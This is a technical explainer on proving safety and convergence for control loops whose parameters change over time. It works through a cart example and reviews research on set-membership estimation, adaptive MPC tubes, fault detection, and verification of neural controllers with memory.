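Engineers can sometimes predict most of a parameter's change. *Deadbeat Robust Model Predictive Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Systems* (2025) considers one case where the parameter can take any value in Θ at each step, and another where the controller measures the parameter at each step and predicts its next values from known dynamics with a bounded error. In the second case, only the prediction error is unknown, and it may be much smaller than the change itself.

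### Lyapunov functions under slow change

A Lyapunov function L(x, θ) that depends on the parameter proves convergence under a rate limit if it also falls when the parameter moves:

L(f(x, θ), θ⁺) < L(x, θ) for every x ≠ 0, every θ ∈ Θ and every θ⁺ ∈ Θ ∩ (θ ⊕ Ω)

The loop A(λ) shows how much this can gain. Its function was the squared length of the current state plus that of the next, |x|² + |A(λ)x|². After a step in which λ changes to λ⁺, the function equals |A(λ)x|² + |A(λ⁺)A(λ)x|². Both expressions contain |A(λ)x|², so the function falls exactly when A(λ⁺)A(λ)x is shorter than x.

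This matrix product multiplies x₁ by 3.61·λ⁺(1 − λ) and x₂ by 3.61·λ(1 − λ⁺). If λ changes by at most δ per step, neither factor can exceed 3.61·((1 + δ)/2)², which is less than 1 when δ < 0.0526.

The loop converges even if λ varies over its whole range from 0 to 1, as long as λ changes by less than 0.0526 per step. Without a rate limit, convergence required λ to stay within about 0.026 of 0.5. No other function could raise the rate limit, because alternating λ between 0.4737 and 0.5263 changes it by 0.0526 per step and keeps the state from shrinking.

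### What a measurement rules out

During a run, the machine's motion carries information about the parameter. *Set-membership estimation* uses it to discard every parameter value that could not have produced the measurements. After each step, Köhler, Andina and colleagues compute the set Δ(t) of values for which the difference between the measured state and the predicted one lies within the known noise bound. If the parameter is constant, its true value lies in every one of these sets, so the controller can intersect them:

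Θ(t) = Θ(t−1) ∩ Δ(t)

Once a parameter value is excluded, the method never has to reconsider it. The exact intersection can keep gaining faces, so the method encloses it in a cube. For p parameters, this requires solving 2p small optimization problems per step.

Add a noise w(k) of at most 0.05 to the cart's motion at each step, and suppose it moves from x(0) = 1 to x(1) = 0.2. Since x(1) = 1 − b + w(0), the gain must be 0.8 + w(0), which lies between 0.75 and 0.85. The next position is x(2) = 0.2·(1 − b) + w(1). What the engineer can predict about it depends on how the gain may change:

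| Model of the gain | Gain in the next step | Predicted x(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | [0.75, 0.85] | [−0.02, 0.10] |
| Changes by at most 0.1 per step | [0.65, 0.95] | [−0.04, 0.12] |
| Free | [0.5, 1.5] | [−0.15, 0.15] |

If the gain can change freely between steps, the engineer knows where the cart is after the first step but can't use this to narrow the range of gains for the second. The engineer can prove that the cart stays clear of the wall at −0.1 only with the other two models.

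When a parameter can change by a limited amount per step, a measurement constrains its current value less as the measurement gets older. The method of Köhler, Andina and colleagues therefore enlarges the set Δ from a measurement j steps old by jΩ before using it, and uses Θ(t) ⊕ jΩ for a prediction j steps ahead. If the cart's gain can change by 0.1 per step, the interval [0.75, 0.85] grows back to the full range within seven steps unless new measurements narrow it.

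New measurements may not do that. The noise leaves an uncertainty of 0.05/|u| in the gain, which is 0.05 for the first command, of size 1, but 0.25 at x = 0.2 and 1 at x = 0.05. Measurements taken while the controller holds the cart at its target therefore give almost no information about the actuator. For this reason, convergence results assume *persistent excitation*, meaning that the states and commands keep varying enough for every parameter to affect the measurements. *Robust adaptive NMPC using ellipsoidal tubes* (2026) notes that under this condition, the sets for a constant parameter shrink to its true value.

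*Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares* (Naderi, Hegazy and Alanwar, 2025) computes reachable sets directly from measurements of a plant whose matrices change by a bounded amount per step. The estimator keeps a matrix zonotope that contains the true matrices. At each step it corrects this set with the new measurement and multiplies the generators by λ^(−1/2), where λ is a *forgetting factor* between 0 and 1.

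How small the factor λ must be depends on the size of the set. With λ = 0.9, the generators grow by about 5 percent, which extends the gain interval [0.75, 0.85] by less than 0.003 at each end, too little to cover a change of 0.1. Covering that change would require tripling the interval's width, so λ would have to be 1/9. The proof by Naderi and colleagues therefore requires λ to be small enough to cover the allowed change, given the size of the current set. A user who keeps a typical value such as 0.95 for the whole run may lose the guarantee when the estimate becomes precise.

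Other methods estimate a single value instead of a set. *Delay-Enabled Adaptive Learning of Time-Varying Parameters* (2026) also learns how fast each parameter changes. Its estimation error tends to zero if the rate is constant and stays bounded if the parameter varies smoothly in some other way. Such an estimate can improve the controller's performance, but a safety proof also needs a numerical bound on the error.

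### When no constant value fits

Suppose the cart moves from x(1) = 0.2 to x(2) = −0.05. Then 0.2·(1 − b) must lie in [−0.1, 0], which requires a gain between 1 and 1.5. The first step required a gain between 0.75 and 0.85, so no constant gain fits both steps under the assumed noise bound.

The measurements do not show which assumption is wrong, the noise bound or the constant gain. The gain rose by at least 0.15 if the noise bound is correct, and the noise reached at least 0.075 if the gain is constant. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues warn in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) that noise bounds chosen too tightly can leave no parameters consistent with the measurements, while loose bounds leave too many.

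A nonempty set can also exclude the true gain. If the true gain is 0.8 and the noise in the first step is 0.06, the cart moves to 0.26 and the estimate becomes [0.69, 0.79]. No later intersection can restore the excluded value. This can always happen when the noise has a bell-shaped distribution, because such noise has no hard bound. For this kind of noise, *Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues, 2026) constructs parameter sets that contain the true value with high probability. A safety proof based on such a set holds with the same probability.

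A parameter may have changed even if the data fit a constant value. If the cart moves from 1 to 0.2 and then to 0.04, a gain of 0.8 fits both moves exactly. But with noise, any gain from 0.55 to 1.05 could have produced the second move, so the gain could have changed considerably between the two moves.

Daniels, Teutsch and colleagues (2025) use refutation to detect faults in *Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults*. They model a fault as a jump at an unknown time to new plant matrices, which then stay fixed. Their method reports a fault when the parameter set becomes empty or no longer contains the healthy plant's matrices. An empty set means that the data come from more than one plant, so the method resets the set to the full range of possible faults.

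Repetitive motion, or motion close to equilibrium, can delay or prevent this. Daniels and colleagues therefore add a term to the controller's objective that rewards commands expected to shrink the parameter set. In their simulations, this method found faults faster than passive observation or a fixed excitation requirement.

A jump in the gain can be detected one step later at the earliest. If the cart is at 0.2 with an estimated gain of 0.75 to 0.85, and the actual gain jumps to 1.5, the next position can be as low as −0.15, so the cart may be past the wall before any measurement reveals the jump. To cover a jump, the prediction has to use the full range of gains at every step, even when all past data fit a narrow range.

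### Estimating the allowed variation from tests

Lützow and colleagues choose a nominal model, add unknown terms that may take new values at every step, and calculate how large the range of these terms must be for the reachable sets to contain all measured runs. They do not try to find the true parameter.

One example is a car brake on a test bench. Its friction coefficient μ is an extra state that follows μ(k+1) = μ(k) + q + w(k), where q is a fixed drift and w(k) is an unknown bounded change. The model therefore limits how fast μ can change, and this limit is estimated from data. In eight braking tests with different temperatures and wet, dry or corroded surfaces, the fitted drift ranged from 0.0003 to 0.0008 per 0.015-second step. The model calibrated on six tests also enclosed the data from the other two.

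The guarantee is statistical. If new runs come from the same conditions as the tests, a new run stays inside the reachable sets with an average probability of at least 1 − n/(m + 1), where n is the number of fitted values and m is the number of tests. With ten fitted values, guaranteeing an average probability of 99 percent requires 999 tests. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that eight tests are far too few for a useful guarantee.

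When the machine changes, Lützow and colleagues let the user choose how much of the old range the new one must contain, from all of it to none. Forgetting old data can make this range smaller, because it then has to cover the behavior seen in fewer tests. In set-membership estimation, forgetting old data makes the parameter set larger, because the set contains every value that the remaining data have not excluded. If there are no data after a change, Lützow and colleagues enlarge the range by a margin based on engineering judgment, which gives no statistical guarantee.

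### Controllers that learn while they run

Adaptive model predictive control uses the shrinking parameter set while planning. For each future step, it computes a set containing every state the plant might be in under the current plan. This sequence of sets, called a *tube*, must stay within the safety limits.

Köhler, Kötting and colleagues (2019), in *A robust adaptive model predictive control framework for nonlinear uncertain systems*, explain that learning does not invalidate a plan because each new parameter set lies inside the previous one, and a smaller set never produces a larger tube. If the controller finds a safe plan at the start, the rest of that plan remains safe at the next step, so the controller always has at least one safe plan. The argument assumes a constant parameter. If the parameter changes at a limited rate, the argument still holds when the first plan used the growing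 sets Θ(t) ⊕ jΩ, because the next parameter set lies inside the one predicted for that step.

These methods often use the parameter's constancy for learning but not for prediction. For example, the tubes of Köhler, Andina and colleagues allow the parameter to take any value in the current parameter set at every step. Petrenz, Köhler and Borrelli (2025) remark in *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* that tubes can be overly conservative for constant uncertain parameters, and give this as a reason for adapting the model online.

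Learning from measurements reduces the loss. Once the cart's gain is known to lie in [0.75, 0.85], the position x(3) lies in [−0.053, 0.075] if the gain is constant and in [−0.055, 0.075] if it varies within that interval. The two models now give almost the same bounds because the measurement has ruled out gains above 1, which make the cart overshoot.

Petrenz and colleagues apply the method to tasks that a machine repeats from the same starting state, and carry the parameter set over from one run to the next. This requires the parameter to stay constant across all runs. If a robot picked up a different load each run, the method would have to start again from the full range of parameter values each time.

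Dey and Bhasin also update the shape of the tube as the parameter set shrinks. An update can leave the planner without a solution, so they keep a robust backup plan that does not depend on learning. Their proof that the parameter set never becomes empty assumes that the plant does not change.

### Reachable sets computed in advance

Computing a new reachable set during a run may take too long. Borquez and colleagues avoid this by learning backward reachable tubes that take the parameter as an input. When the parameter changes, the controller looks up the tube for the new value.

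In their collision-avoidance example, an engine failure suddenly lowers the evading vehicle's maximum turning rate from 5 to 2.5 radians per second. When the controller kept using the old tube, the vehicle continued toward its goal for too long and collided with the other vehicle. It narrowly avoided the collision when the controller switched to the new tube, because it began evading immediately.

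However, the escape depended on luck, because the vehicle was already inside the unsafe tube for the lower turning rate when the engine failed. The controller could only delay a collision until the engine recovered. Each tube is computed for a parameter value that stays constant, so to survive a sudden failure, the vehicle would have to stay outside the tube for the lower turning rate even while its engine works. If the turning rate can only decline slowly, one could account for the decline in the tubes by giving the parameter a bounded unknown derivative instead of a zero derivative.

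Looking up a tube also requires knowing the parameter. If measurements narrow the parameter to a set of values, a loop with a fixed neural controller is safe when its state lies outside the tube for every value in that set.

*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) considers people near a self-driving car. Its parameters, which may change over time, describe what a person may do and how far the prediction model can be trusted. The car updates the set of places the person could reach as these parameters change.

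### Neural controllers with memory

A neural controller can do its own estimation if it has a memory that carries over from one step to the next. In the unknown-gain loop without noise, the first command is −1 and the cart moves to x(1) = 1 − b(0), so the controller can calculate the gain from the cart's movement. Suppose it then commands −x(1)/b(0), a division that a network can approximate. The next position is

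x(2) = x(1)·(1 − b(1)/b(0))

With a constant gain, the cart lands exactly on its target. If the gain changes, the controller corrects for an actuator that no longer exists:

| Gain | x(2) without memory | x(2) with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | [0, 0.25] | 0 |
| Changes by at most 0.1 | [−0.0025, 0.25] | [−0.1, 0.067] |
| Free | [−0.25, 0.25] | [−1, 0.086] |

The worst case is a gain of 0.5 followed by 1.5. The controller estimates a gain of 0.5 and doubles its command just as the gain rises to 1.5. With memory, x(2) can fall to −δ, whereas without memory it cannot fall below −δ²/4. Learning therefore makes the choice between the two parameter models matter more, because the cart is sure to stay at or above −0.1 only if the gain changes by at most 0.1, compared with 0.63 without memory.

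*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) found a similar effect in a trained network. The controller was an LSTM, a type of network with memory, trained in simulations with widely varying physical parameters. In each of 10,000 simulated trials, the hand had to flip a cube 50 times. The first flip took longest, and the time per flip then fell by about 1.6 seconds to roughly 4 seconds. A separate network predicted from the LSTM's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, and its accuracy rose from near chance to over 80 percent.

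When the researchers erased the hand's memory after the 10th and 30th flips, the hand slowed down but rarely dropped the cube. When they instead kept the memory and changed the physical parameters, the hand failed more often, probably because it acted as if the old parameters still applied. When they disabled a joint mid-trial, the hand adapted but never quite caught up with one whose joint had been disabled from the start. The paper suggests that the memory may have kept some outdated information, or that the latter hand had more time to learn.

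More recent walking robots cope with some sudden changes. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) added a 5-kilogram load to a real four-legged robot while it walked, or suddenly restricted the joints of one leg. The robot typically fell soon afterwards without adaptation but kept walking with it, although the adaptive version sometimes failed in extreme settings. *CARO* (2026) doubled the torso mass of 100 simulated robots from 5.6 to 11.2 kilograms mid-stride, and its controller responded without estimating the mass explicitly. In *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (2026), a network with memory inferred the wind from recent motion, and replacing it with a memoryless network made control worse, especially in hovering.

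Such trials show that a controller handled the particular changes the experimenters tried. Some tests do not include changes during a run. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) draws 14 hidden parameters of a simulated running robot, such as friction and limb lengths, at the start of each episode and then keeps them fixed, so good results in that test are evidence only for unknown constants.

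A proof has to include the memory h in the state and track triples (x, θ, h). The link between θ and h matters as much as the link between θ and x. If a tool does not preserve the link between θ and h, the computed set pairs a strong actuator with the memory produced by a weak one, and the cart appears to reach −1 even if its gain is constant.

Verification tools for such controllers rarely handle uncertain parameters. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) extends interval and linear bounds to networks with memory in a closed loop, and also offers a slower method without over-approximation. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes exact reachable sets for loops in which both the controller and the plant model are ReLU networks with memory. It uses *hybrid zonotopes*, in which some factors can only be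 −1 or 1, so one set can represent both the on and off states of a neuron. These sets also preserve the relation between the memory at one step and the state at the next.

Their plant has no uncertain parameter. An unknown constant push could be added as an extra coordinate that the network passes on unchanged, and the reachable sets would remain exact. An unknown gain would multiply the command. A ReLU network can only approximate that product, so the analysis would need a bound on the approximation error.

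Zhang and Xu also assume that the memory is empty at the start. A parameter jump mid-run is equivalent to a new run that starts with a memory full of outdated information. To cover the jump, the analysis has to start from every combination of state and memory that the loop could have reached before it, paired with every new parameter value.
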